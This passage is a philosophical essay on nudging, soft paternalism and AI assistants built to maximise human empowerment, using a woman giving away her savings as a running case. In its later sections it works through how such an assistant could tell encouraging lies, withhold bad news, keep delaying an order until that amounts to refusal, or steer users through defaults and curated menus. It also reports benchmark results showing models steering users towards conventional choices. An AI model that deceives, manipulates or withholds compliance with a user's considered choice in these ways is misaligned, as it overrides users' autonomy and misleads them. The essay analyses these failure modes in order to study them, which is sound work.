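Many writers call nudging "soft paternalism", presumably because it is gentle. This is confusing because soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense depends on whether a choice is voluntary enough, while nudging is a way of influencing choices. A soft paternalist may use force, and someone may nudge people away from an entirely voluntary choice.

| | The choice is not voluntary enough | The choice is voluntary enough |
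|---|---|---|
| **Nudge** | An employee means to join the pension plan but has lost the form. Her employer enrols her automatically. | A diner knows what cake does to his health and wants it anyway. The canteen puts the fruit first and the cake last. |
| **Force or prohibition** | A drunk man is about to email his resignation. A friend takes his phone away. | A motorcyclist knows the risks and likes the wind in his hair. The law makes him wear a helmet. |

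The friend who takes the phone is a soft paternalist even though he does not act gently, while the canteen's gentle treatment of the diner is hard paternalism, if it counts as paternalism at all.

A nudge may not count as paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Thaler and Sunstein's definition of paternalism doesn't require any interference with liberty or autonomy, so "benevolence" would describe it just as well. If a canteen nudges a diner away from cake by placing it a few steps away, but where he can still see it, he has hardly lost any liberty. He would lose more if the canteen kept the cake in a back room and served it only to people who knew to ask. Whether the nudge interferes with his autonomy is harder to settle, and depends on how it influences him.

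Most real policies don't fit in a single cell, because they affect many people at once. Automatic enrolment enrols both the employee who lost the form and a colleague who has decided to pay off her debts before saving anything. The employer doesn't know which is which. An easy opt-out partly solves this, because the colleague can leave without anyone examining her reasons. This is probably the most useful thing nudging offers a soft paternalist. But the opt-out helps her only if she notices she has been enrolled and acts on it, and even people with firm preferences put off paperwork.

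The same distinction applies to the woman who orders her assistant to give away her savings. If she has thought the gift through, a nudge towards keeping the money opposes a voluntary choice just as a refusal would, but she can ignore the nudge.

### Do nudges bypass reasoning?

In an experiment at an office where workers were supposed to pay for their coffee, researchers hung a painting of a pair of eyes above the coffee pot, and more workers paid. Most of those questioned afterwards either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 to nudges that work by exploiting flaws in people's decision-making. They argued that such nudges reduce people's control over their own deliberation, even if every option remains open.

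The objection doesn't apply to every nudge. A label or a reminder gives someone a reason to act and leaves her to consider it. Defaults are less clear. Thaler and Sunstein offer two explanations for their power. One is inertia, since changing anything takes time and effort, and the other is that employees take the default as a recommendation from someone who has thought about what suits most people. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for this objection, although Thaler and Sunstein say it doesn't matter for their purposes. An employee who follows what she takes to be sensible advice is responding to a reason, even if not a very good one, while an employee who stays in the plan because filling in the form is too much effort is not responding to a reason in this sense.

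Defenders of nudging reply that a random arrangement of the food would influence people and bypass their reasoning just as much. That is true, but only a deliberate arrangement lets one person direct another's choice. People can reasonably object to that even if they would have eaten the same lunch either way.

A better reply is that many nudges work without secrecy. In a study of end-of-life care, a default was just as effective when people were told that the researchers had chosen it because defaults usually work. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review published in October 2026, reports that disclosure generally doesn't affect whether a nudge works, and neither does whether people are deciding automatically or deliberately. The review finds that success depends instead on whether the nudge favours something people already wanted. If that is right, nudges mostly help people do what they were already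 inclined to do, and the diner who really wants cake will usually get it.

Disclosure alone doesn't show that people are reasoning about the choice, because someone can know about a default and still be too lazy to change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more demanding test, under which a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of its influence, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her choice. By this test, automatic enrolment probably doesn't limit the autonomy of most employees, while a subliminal message in a cinema probably does limit that of most of the audience.

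Asking people whether a nudge feels manipulative may be less informative than it seems. Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum found that left-wing respondents usually approved of a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and disapproved when it served a conservative one, while right-wing respondents did the opposite.

### Knowing what people judge to be better

If a nudge has to make people better off by their own judgement, its designer needs to know what that judgement is. This is a problem for Thaler and Sunstein, because they argue that people often have no stable preferences that don't depend on how the options are presented. An employee might approve of saving if her employer enrols her in a savings plan by default, and approve of spending if it doesn't. In that case, the employer can't use her judgement to choose the default.

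Thaler and Sunstein would prefer to weigh the costs and benefits of each arrangement directly. Where this is impractical, they suggest three substitutes, and the pension example shows the limits of each.

An employer could set the default to whatever most employees would choose if they had to decide. But the majority may be badly informed, and its choice may depend on the existing default. The employer could also make everyone choose explicitly, which avoids guessing what they want but doesn't make anyone better informed. Or it could pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. Very few people leave a pension plan after automatic enrolment. They might be content, or they might not have got round to leaving, since inertia was the reason for using a default in the first place.

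The best evidence for automatic enrolment comes from companies with opt-in pensions, where most employees eventually join if the employer matches contributions. They join despite inertia, which suggests that they want a pension. Thaler and Sunstein admit that some employees may still lose out from automatic enrolment, especially those who are short of cash.

Sunstein now adds that people also have preferences about whether to choose. Someone who finds pensions boring may be glad to leave the decision to her employer, and he argues that respecting this wish isn't paternalistic. This seems right when she has expressed the wish, but a planner who assumes it could use the assumption to justify almost any default.

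None of these methods helps much with unusual choices. Most people would not give away all their savings, but that is very weak evidence about whether a particular woman would be glad to have done so. An employer can also learn from employees who later opt out, whereas her gift can't be undone.

### How well do nudges work?

Researchers often measure a nudge's effect by $d$, the difference between the average outcomes of people who were nudged and people who weren't, divided by the standard deviation. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined over 200 studies of more than two million people and reported an average of $d=0.45$, later corrected to 0.43. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the people who weren't nudged. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, worked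 better than information or reminders.

However, studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several ways of correcting for this bias. The estimate fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when the analysis used only the most precise result from each study. For information nudges, there was strong evidence that the average effect is zero.

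But the title of their article is easy to misread. The main analysis was inconclusive for nudges overall, and for structural nudges in particular, because the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. The analysis with the most precise results gave weak evidence for an overall effect. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differ between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

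Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception for defaults, which they thought could have large and consistent effects.

The dispute continues. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) observes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The corrections rely on the inference that many negative results went unpublished, which depends partly on the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same with fewer missing studies. Even under the existing models, the positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

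This is a good criticism of anyone who concludes that nudges never work. But averaging only the positive effects always gives a positive number, and someone designing a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Looking at trials that nobody selected for publication avoids most of these statistical arguments. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for government bodies. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of journal articles. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

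An increase of 1.4 percentage points means that 14 more people in every thousand pay a bill or return a form. That may well be worth the price of a redesigned letter, but it is far smaller than the 37-point jump in pension enrolment. The nudge units' average excludes true default changes, such as automatic enrolment. Including them barely changes the average, perhaps because the units ran so few.

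More recent reviews also find small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods, and their average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, estimated a 98% probability that such interventions have no average effect on environmental behaviour. However, only 11 of their 144 estimates came from nudges, and those slightly favoured an effect. The overall result was also inconclusive when they used only one family of corrections.

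Most nudges probably have little effect, but defaults can have a large one. This is uncomfortable for defenders of nudging, because defaults are also among the nudges most open to the objection that they bypass people's reasoning. Labels let people judge for themselves, but often don't change their behaviour.

Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, argues that weak effects make nudging harder to justify morally as well as financially. Many of the objections to nudging don't depend on how well a nudge works, so its harms don't necessarily shrink along with its benefits. For example, if it is wrong for a government to influence people secretly, then a government that secretly nudges a thousand people wrongs all of them, even if only 14 act differently.

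### Why not use coercion instead?

Some paternalists think that Thaler and Sunstein don't go far enough. If people make serious mistakes and nudges barely help, they argue, it seems strange to insist on leaving people free to make those mistakes. The philosopher Sarah Conly, as Sunstein summarises her, would allow coercion whenever it does more good than harm, and denies that an appeal to free choice always rules it out. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes accuse advocates of nudging of documenting human error at length and then avoiding the obvious remedy.

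Sunstein answers that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, and may know better than any official how to live their own lives. But he treats libertarian paternalism as a presumption that evidence can overcome. Where the evidence is very strong, as he thinks it may be for seatbelts, he would accept a mandate even if its only purpose was to protect people from their own mistakes.

Sunstein and Feinberg disagree here. Sunstein and Thaler wrote in 2003 that it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice always override concern for people's welfare, at least in the settings they discussed. They valued the right to opt out partly because it limits the damage that confused or ill-motivated planners can do, whereas Feinberg valued it because a person's life is hers to run. Both reasons support letting the woman make her gift while it is unclear what is good for her. If a planner became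 certain that the gift would ruin her life, Sunstein's reason for letting her make it would be much weaker, but Feinberg's would be just as strong.

Libertarians worry that the presumption in favour of free choice will erode in practice. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, warns that automatic enrolment could lead to compulsory saving through a series of small steps that each look like a reasonable compromise. It compares this with smoking bans, which began on aeroplanes and spread to bars. The comparison is imperfect, since smoke in a bar also harms other people. But someone who accepts a default only because it is easy to opt out has good reason to check that opting out stays easy.

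### Boosts

Other critics think nudgers gave up on people's judgement too quickly. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed "boosts", which improve a person's ability to make decisions and let her decide whether to use it. Automatic enrolment makes someone save more, whereas a boost might teach her to work out how much she needs to save.

Herzog and Hertwig give a medical example. Suppose 10% of the patients who walk into a clinic have sepsis. Of those who have it, 80% show certain symptoms, and so do 10% of those who don't. Many people find it hard to work out how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. It is much easier when they think about 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too. So the probability is

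$$\frac{8}{8+9}\approx 47\%$$

A doctor who learns to do this can use it for any test and any disease. A nudge usually works only while it is in place, but a successful long-term boost should last after the training ends. Such a boost also can't work in secret, because the learner has to cooperate.

Boosts can also teach people to nudge themselves. Users of an app called one sec choose which other apps they want to open less often, and it then makes them wait a few seconds each time they try to open one. After six weeks, they opened those apps 57% less. A paternalist might impose a similar delay, but the users chose this one and can switch it off.

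Hertwig and his colleagues don't reject nudges completely, but they think nudging is questionable when people's goals are uncertain or differ widely, or when whoever designs the options may not be benevolent. Boosts require people to be able and motivated to learn, so they may help those who are already doing well more than those who are not. Boosts were also among the interventions whose average effect Kaiser and colleagues found to be so small.

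Sunstein says that many people find it hard to tell boosts from educative nudges, and for a single decision the difference nearly disappears. A woman about to give away her savings has no time for a course in financial planning, but someone could show her how many years of rent the money would pay for. Herzog and Hertwig would probably call this a short-term boost, and Sunstein would call it an educative nudge. Either way, she would understand her choice better and still be free to make it.

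## Warning and delaying

Showing the woman how many years of rent her savings would cover is a warning, the mildest response an assistant can make to her order. Delaying the transfer is stronger because it uses up her time. Both can help establish whether she means what she ordered. But an assistant that values open options also has a reason to delay the transfer when she plainly means it, because the delay keeps her options open for longer.

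### Why soft paternalists allow warnings

Ignorance makes a choice less voluntary, and a warning can remove that ignorance. Mill would have allowed a warning even at a bridge that was merely risky. In Feinberg's rule, $v$ is the degree to which a choice is voluntary. Most interventions respond to a low $v$, but a true warning can raise it. If the woman understands that the charity will never return the money and then repeats her order, her choice is more voluntary than before, and the assistant has less reason to interfere.

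Many people wouldn't call a true warning paternalism, since it leaves the user as free as she was. Saying nothing may be more paternalistic, for instance if the assistant withheld the charity's refund policy to spare her feelings.

There are exceptions, such as when the user has said that she has thought about the risks and doesn't want to discuss them. Repeating the same warning a fifth time also tells her nothing new, so if it changes her mind, it probably does so by wearing her down.

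### How information adds to a person's power

Suppose a person in a room with a closed door and a lever doesn't know that the lever opens the door. Her channel capacity, computed from how the room actually works, is 1 bit, because she can end up inside or outside depending on what she does. Her capacity is still 1 bit after someone tells her what the lever does.

Goal-based power does change. Say that her possible goals are to stay and to leave, and that when she wants to leave she happens to try the lever one time in four. Ignoring delay, and with $\zeta=2$, her power is

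$$\log_2(1^2+0.25^2)\approx 0.09\text{ bits}$$

Once someone tells her what the lever does, she can leave whenever she wants, and her power rises to $\log_2(1^2+1^2)=1$ bit. An assistant that maximised this measure would therefore have a reason to inform people. Heitzig and Potham expect it to provide useful information and teach skills, though this is an intuition they haven't proved.

The same reasoning supports warning the woman about her savings. One possible goal is to help the charity and still pay her rent. If she wrongly believes she can get the money back, she will probably fail at that goal, and the warning lets her give a smaller sum instead. Another possible goal is to give everything away, which she can still do after the warning. So the measure gives the assistant a reason to tell her the facts, but no reason to exaggerate them.

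### Encouraging beliefs that are false

If an assistant maximises empowerment computed from what a person believes she can do, it has as much reason to tell her encouraging lies as encouraging truths. The argument for using her beliefs is that a lever she doesn't know about is of little use to her. Telling her that the lever works raises her empowerment from 0 bits to 1, but it would rise by the same amount if the lever did nothing. The assistant would also have many more encouraging lies than truths to choose from.

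The assistant would also have a reason to withhold bad news. While the woman thinks the charity gives refunds, she believes she will still have a choice after the transfer. Warning her that it gives none would remove an option she thought she had, so her score would fall and the assistant would lose points, even though this is the fact she most needs.

One reply is that lying doesn't work for long, because a person who pulls a dead lever stops trusting whoever recommended it, and an assistant she doesn't trust can no longer empower her by telling her things. This argument is strongest for claims she can check and assistants she uses often. It is weak for a single irreversible decision, and weaker still for false warnings. If the assistant tells her that the charity is a fraud and she keeps her money, she may never find out that it was honest.

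A better approach is to compute a person's power from how the world really works, and to use her beliefs only to predict what she will do. Heitzig and Potham's measure can work this way. Falsely telling her that a broken lever works would then not increase her computed power, because pulling it won't get her out.

But Heitzig and Potham concede that their assistant might still mislead people about one another. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to pay half the cost of a well, but only if they expect the other to pay. Both are pessimistic, so neither pays. If the assistant falsely tells each that the other has already promised to pay, both pay and get water, so the lie increases their real power.

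Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the assistant for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant itself predicts. They propose measuring this gap as a divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour will pay, but has led the other to believe it is 90%, one common form of divergence gives

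$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

The penalty discourages lying, but the assistant would still lie whenever the gain in power outweighed the penalty. The penalty also covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from falsely telling the woman that large gifts face a ruinous tax, which could preserve her savings and many of her later options. A flat rule against deception seems safer, but the approach would lose some of its appeal, since Heitzig and Potham hoped that safe behaviour would follow from the objective without separate rules.

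### How many times should an assistant ask?

Heitzig and Potham work out how many times an assistant should ask for confirmation in a simple case. A person wants the assistant to do either A or B. At each step she gives the answer she intends with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\epsilon$. Before she starts, the assistant chooses a number $k$ and commits to acting once she has given an order and confirmed it $k-1$ times. If she fails to confirm, she starts again. Each step of waiting multiplies the value of reaching her goal by $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1.

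There are three ways a round can end. She may give the right answer all $k$ times, and the assistant does what she wanted. She may give the wrong answer all $k$ times, and it does the opposite. Or her answers may conflict, and the round begins again. Adding up the chances of success over all possible rounds gives her discounted probability of getting what she wants:

$$C_k=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right]}$$

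The expression in square brackets is the probability of a conflicting round. With a 10% mistake rate and $\gamma=0.99$, the results are as follows.

| Confirmations after the order | $C_k$ | Her power | Chance of the wrong action | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.67 bits | 10% | 1 |
| One | 0.964 | 0.89 bits | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Two | 0.958 | 0.88 bits | 0.1% | 4.1 |

The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once. The first confirmation prevents most mistakes and takes less than 1.5 steps on average. The second prevents only about one more mistake in a hundred but adds 1.7 steps, and she loses about 1% with each step. With six confirmations, $C_k$ falls to 0.868, which is worse than not asking.

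The best number of confirmations rises with the mistake rate and then falls. With the same discount, it is by the formula zero at a mistake rate of 1%, one at 10% and two at 30%. At 50% it is zero again, because each answer is then no better than a coin toss. Urgency is also a reason to ask less. If each step of waiting reduced the value to her by 10%, the assistant should obey at once even with a 10% mistake rate. An assistant that maximised channel capacity, which ignores mistakes, would have no reason to ask.

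One of the strong assumptions behind this result is that her mistakes are independent, so that someone who gives the wrong order by accident will probably notice when the assistant asks about it. This is realistic for a slip of the finger. But if the woman believes that the charity gives refunds, she will give the same answer every time. If all the mistakes were of this kind, one confirmation would lower her prospects from 0.891 to $0.99^2\times 0.9\approx 0.882$, since it would take time and catch no mistakes. To find her mistake, the assistant would have to ask a different question, such as what she would do if she needed the money next year.

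A confirmation request gives little protection if the user approves it without reading it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". If an assistant asked a user to confirm every £5 payment, she might not read the question when it concerned her life savings.

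Unlike Feinberg's standard, the formula has no term for how bad a mistake would be. The assistant would ask equally often about a gift of £20 and a gift of everything she owns if her mistake rate and the loss from waiting were the same for both.

Heitzig and Potham also assume that the assistant values only the person's present power, meaning her power just before she gives her order. The assistant ignores how long she keeps that power and what she can do afterwards. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable but removes one of their two reasons for delay.

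### Two reasons for delay

Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for the assistant to wait before carrying out an order. The first is that the order may be a mistake. The second is that the person can no longer change her mind once the assistant has carried out an irreversible order, so waiting lets her keep control of the decision for longer. They mention the two reasons together, but the reasons have very different implications for paternalism.

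Catching mistakes is a soft paternalist reason to delay. It justifies waiting only until the assistant knows whether the woman's choice is voluntary enough. How long this takes depends on what might be wrong. She can check for a mistyped amount in seconds, while someone who has been drinking may need until morning. For someone in the first days of grief, a delay of a few weeks might be reasonable for a gift of this size.

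Keeping the decision open is a hard paternalist reason for delay, because it applies even when the choice is fully voluntary. Suppose the woman has planned her gift for ten years, taken advice and arranged somewhere to live, and there is no mistake to find. Waiting another week would still let her keep the money or give it away during that week, so an assistant that valued her later power would have some reason to wait, and it would have the same reason a week later.

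Heitzig and Potham reply that their assistant will eventually obey, since otherwise the person could never attain the goal behind her order. That rules out waiting forever in their model, but the assistant could still obey too late if, for example, she wanted to help during this year's famine.

Someone could defend a short delay even for a hard paternalist reason, since waiting a few days would do her little harm and Feinberg came to give paternalistic reasons a small weight. That defence may be right, but the assistant shouldn't then present the delay as a check for mistakes, because she would reasonably expect it to end once she gave a convincing answer.

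### Cooling-off periods and endless delay

The law already uses delay to protect people from hasty choices. Buyers in the United States have three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, and shoppers in the European Union can usually return goods bought online within 14 days. Both rules have good soft paternalist justifications, because a doorstep seller can pressure a buyer and an online shopper can't inspect the goods.

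Under these rules, the buyer gets what she wants immediately and also gains the option of undoing the purchase, so even someone who cared only about her power could approve of them. But nobody can undo the woman's gift, so any cooling-off period has to come before the transfer.

A closer parallel is the waiting period of a few days that some American states require between issuing a marriage licence and the wedding. It delays couples who met last week as well as those who have lived together for twenty years. Lawmakers can still defend it on soft paternalist grounds, because they can't examine every couple and a short wait for everyone may be the least intrusive way to catch the hasty ones. An assistant has less of an excuse, because if it has helped the woman plan her gift for two years, it already has most of the evidence that a waiting period is meant to produce.

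Delay is easiest to justify when the person has chosen it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. If the woman told her assistant last year to hold any payment above £5,000 for two days, the assistant is following her own instructions when it holds the transfer. It is harder to decide whether she may cancel that instruction today, because her earlier decision conflicts with her present one.

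A legal waiting period also ends on a known date without anyone's approval, but an assistant's delay may not. If the assistant decides each morning whether to obey that day or the next, and it values keeping her options open, it may choose to wait every time, which amounts to a permanent refusal. Even one delay can amount to refusal if the charity has to raise the money by Friday.

Committing in advance would solve much of this problem. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in an idealised case with a perfectly rational person, an assistant that can commit in advance to how it will respond does at least as well by committing, because people can plan better when they know its response. In the savings case, this suggests that the assistant should tell the woman at the start how long she will have to wait and what she has to confirm, then make the transfer once she has done both. It could fairly reopen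 the question if it discovered something new, such as a threat from a relative, but not merely because the money had not yet been transferred.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec*, make as many of their instructions as possible easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". They compare the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

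The document also recommends that, if the user may have made a mistake, the assistant should ask before doing anything with serious consequences and should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show the user a list of the newsletters first and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them, making that change only if the user agrees.

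Under these rules, an assistant would probably tell the woman that the transfer is final, ask her to confirm it, and then send the money. It could do little else to protect her, because it must stay within the tasks she has agreed to, even when going beyond them seems best for her. It couldn't, for example, move some of the money to another account for safety.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers. The second also clarifies how assistants should handle false premises. The notes mention no change to the rules on confirmation or final decisions.

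Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. When a legal activity would endanger only the person asking for help, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. This leaves more to judgement than OpenAI's rule because "generally" allows exceptions, plausibly including the loss of all her savings.

Neither company trains its assistants to maximise empowerment. OpenAI's rules exclude it, because they forbid the assistant from pursuing any goal that doesn't follow from its instructions. So although the behaviour of current assistants can show how warnings and delays work in practice, it is poor evidence of what an empowerment maximiser would do.

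AI models do not always follow their written rules. OpenAI tested how consistently its models followed the *Model Spec* as a whole, and reported compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What assistants actually do

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they considered supportive of human agency, which they defined as a person's capacity to wilfully shape her future by acting. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and automatic filtering selected 500 varied ones. Another model then scored each tested model's replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault. For example, a reply lost four points if its clarifying questions missed the most important unknown fact.

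| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
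| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to warnings and delays. Most models guessed the missing fact, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10% for asking about it. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, so the average was already out of date for the best models when the study appeared. Most developers' models usually neither repeated the false statement nor pointed it out. They might have given the woman with the wrong idea about refunds a helpful reply without warning her.

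High scores on the first test don't show that a model asks the right amount. Every message in the test lacked something important, so a model that always asked questions would not have scored lower. In the test of important decisions, the imaginary users want the model to decide for them, unlike the user in the savings case. That test is therefore more relevant to people's growing reliance on advice than to the savings case.

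The result for unusual values is probably the most worrying for the woman. In these tests the user must choose between something odd that they care about, such as palindromes, and a conventional benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, but they scored lowest here, at 25.1%, because they tended to steer people back towards the conventional benefit. Meta's scored highest, at 56.2%. A model can apparently leave a decision to the user and still push her towards the ordinary choice. Models may respect a religious or moral conviction more than a fondness for palindromes, but Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately left such values out of the tests.

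People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 crowdworkers marked some of the replies, one person's marks agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main marking model agreed with the average person somewhat better, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the scores as targets, which seems wise.

A later experiment, *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026), tested how three models respond to users whose distress might make their choices less voluntary. In one script, a user who has had a terrible day and feels past her prime at thirty asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. Claude 4.6 told her in all 100 runs that a purchase wouldn't solve the problem, and never helped her choose one. GPT 5.4 gave a similar warning in 86 runs but assisted with or endorsed the purchase in 74, and Grok 4.1 did both in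 98. Two other scripts, about meeting someone famous and about losing weight with drugs or surgery, produced much the same split. Lee ran all 900 sessions at settings that minimise variation, so the repeated runs add little evidence beyond the three scripts.

Lee criticises all three models, but uses the term "adaptive capitulation" only for sympathising with the user, discouraging the purchase and then helping with it anyway. This judgement seems too harsh for the handbag. Buying a bag is a modest risk, and the buyer can often return it, so even a choice made in distress may be voluntary enough by Feinberg's standard. A soft paternalist would recommend roughly what the model did, which was to warn her and then help. Appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery require a higher standard, so Claude's caution is easier to defend in those cases.

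The experiment cannot show whether Claude was delaying or refusing. Claude asked an average of four questions in its reply about the bag, possibly to find out what the user wanted. But the script ended there, so she couldn't answer them and ask again.

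## Steering by menus, defaults and advice

Warnings and delays usually come after a person has said what she wants, but an assistant can steer her earlier by choosing which options to show, which one to preselect and what to recommend. She may never notice this steering, so she has less chance to object than when an assistant asks her to confirm an order. Whether an assistant that maximises empowerment would steer people depends largely on how it measures empowerment.

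### How the three measures score a default

An invented example shows how much the measures differ. An office worker chooses soup or salad for lunch every day, and an assistant orders it for him. He wants each equally often but taps the wrong button one time in ten. Then the assistant starts preselecting soup. The table gives three ways the worker might react.

| Situation | Days with soup | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
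|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.696 bits |
| He sometimes forgets to change the default. He gets soup 98% of the times he wants it, and salad 82% of the times he wants that. | 58% | 1 bit | 0.98 bits | 0.707 bits |
| He rarely bothers to change it. He always gets soup when he wants it, but salad only 20% of the times he wants that. | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.06 bits |
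| He comes to want soup every day, and still gets the wrong dish one time in ten. | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.696 bits |

Empowerment in the original sense, channel capacity, stays at 1 bit throughout because he can always order either dish. Effective empowerment depends on what he actually orders. When he has soup nine days in ten, his order carries only

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

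A person's empowerment falls by the same amount whether a default changes his tastes or keeps him from the salad he wants. It would also fall if he had asked for the default himself.

The mild default raises goal-based power slightly, from $\log_2(0.90^2+0.90^2)\approx 0.696$ bits to $\log_2(0.98^2+0.82^2)\approx 0.707$. His average success rate is 90% in both cases, but squaring the rates gives more weight to the goal he attains more reliably. His power would still be higher than before if his success with salad fell to 81.5%, even though the default would then cause more mistakes than it prevented.

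An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to set or avoid the mild default. One that maximised effective empowerment would avoid it, and one that maximised goal-based power would set it. Heitzig and Potham's assistant might not set the default, though, because the gain in goal-based power is tiny and their assistant only tends towards higher scores. The heavier default in the third row cuts goal-based power to almost nothing, which counts in that measure's favour.

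The last row is more troubling because goal-based power does not depend on which goals he actually has. An assistant could therefore talk him out of ever wanting salad without lowering its score.

The measure also gives the same score to a default in favour of salad. That hardly matters for lunch, but it matters for the woman who wants to give away all her savings. Suppose her assistant shows her two buttons, one to give the money away and one to keep it, and can preselect either. Her present power is the same either way. If the assistant also values her later power, it will preselect keeping the money, because she can still give it away tomorrow.

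Soft paternalists have a good argument for the same default, which is that she can correct the mistake if she keeps the money by accident but not if she gives it away. That argument no longer applies once she has deliberately chosen to give. But the value of her later options would still be a reason to make the button for giving smaller or move it to another page.

### How long should a menu be?

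An assistant that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, since each new outcome adds to that capacity. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would stop adding options at some point, because people make more mistakes when choosing from longer lists.

They consider a person who chooses from $k$ options, each of which attains a different goal. She is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that she is more likely to pick better options but sometimes picks worse ones. A number $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. If the right option is worth 1 to her and all the others are worth 0, she picks the right one with probability

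$$C_k=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

All $k$ goals are equally attainable, so her power is

$$I_k=\log_2\left(k\,C_k^{\zeta}\right)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta}-\zeta\log_2\left(e^{\beta}+k-1\right)$$

Adding an option raises the first term but makes her more likely to choose wrongly. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{1}{k}=\frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

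With $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, this gives about 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance that she picks the right one | Goal-based power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | -0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

Fifty options would understandably be too many for her, but she still chooses wrongly 40% of the time from the supposedly ideal menu of six. Being more careful doesn't help her much, because the assistant would respond with a longer menu. With $\beta=4$, it would offer her about 54 options, and she would choose correctly only about half the time.

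A higher $\zeta$ would produce shorter menus. With $\zeta=4$ and $\beta=2$, the best menu has two options, and she picks the right one 88% of the time. Asking her to confirm her choice would catch some mistakes. The model assumes that she is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but in practice people can search a list or sort it by price. The general conclusion that menus should be limited seems more trustworthy than any particular number.

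### Who chooses the six options?

The formula determines how many options to show, but not which ones. There are nearly 16 million ways to choose six options from fifty. If the user is equally likely to make mistakes with each set, they all give her the same present power, because under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, power depends only on how attainable goals are, not on their content.

An assistant that looked further ahead would have a reason to prefer some menus to others. It could show the woman six things to do with her savings, all of which would leave her with money or property she could use later. The menu would be the right length and every option might be sensible, but it would leave out the gift she wants to make.

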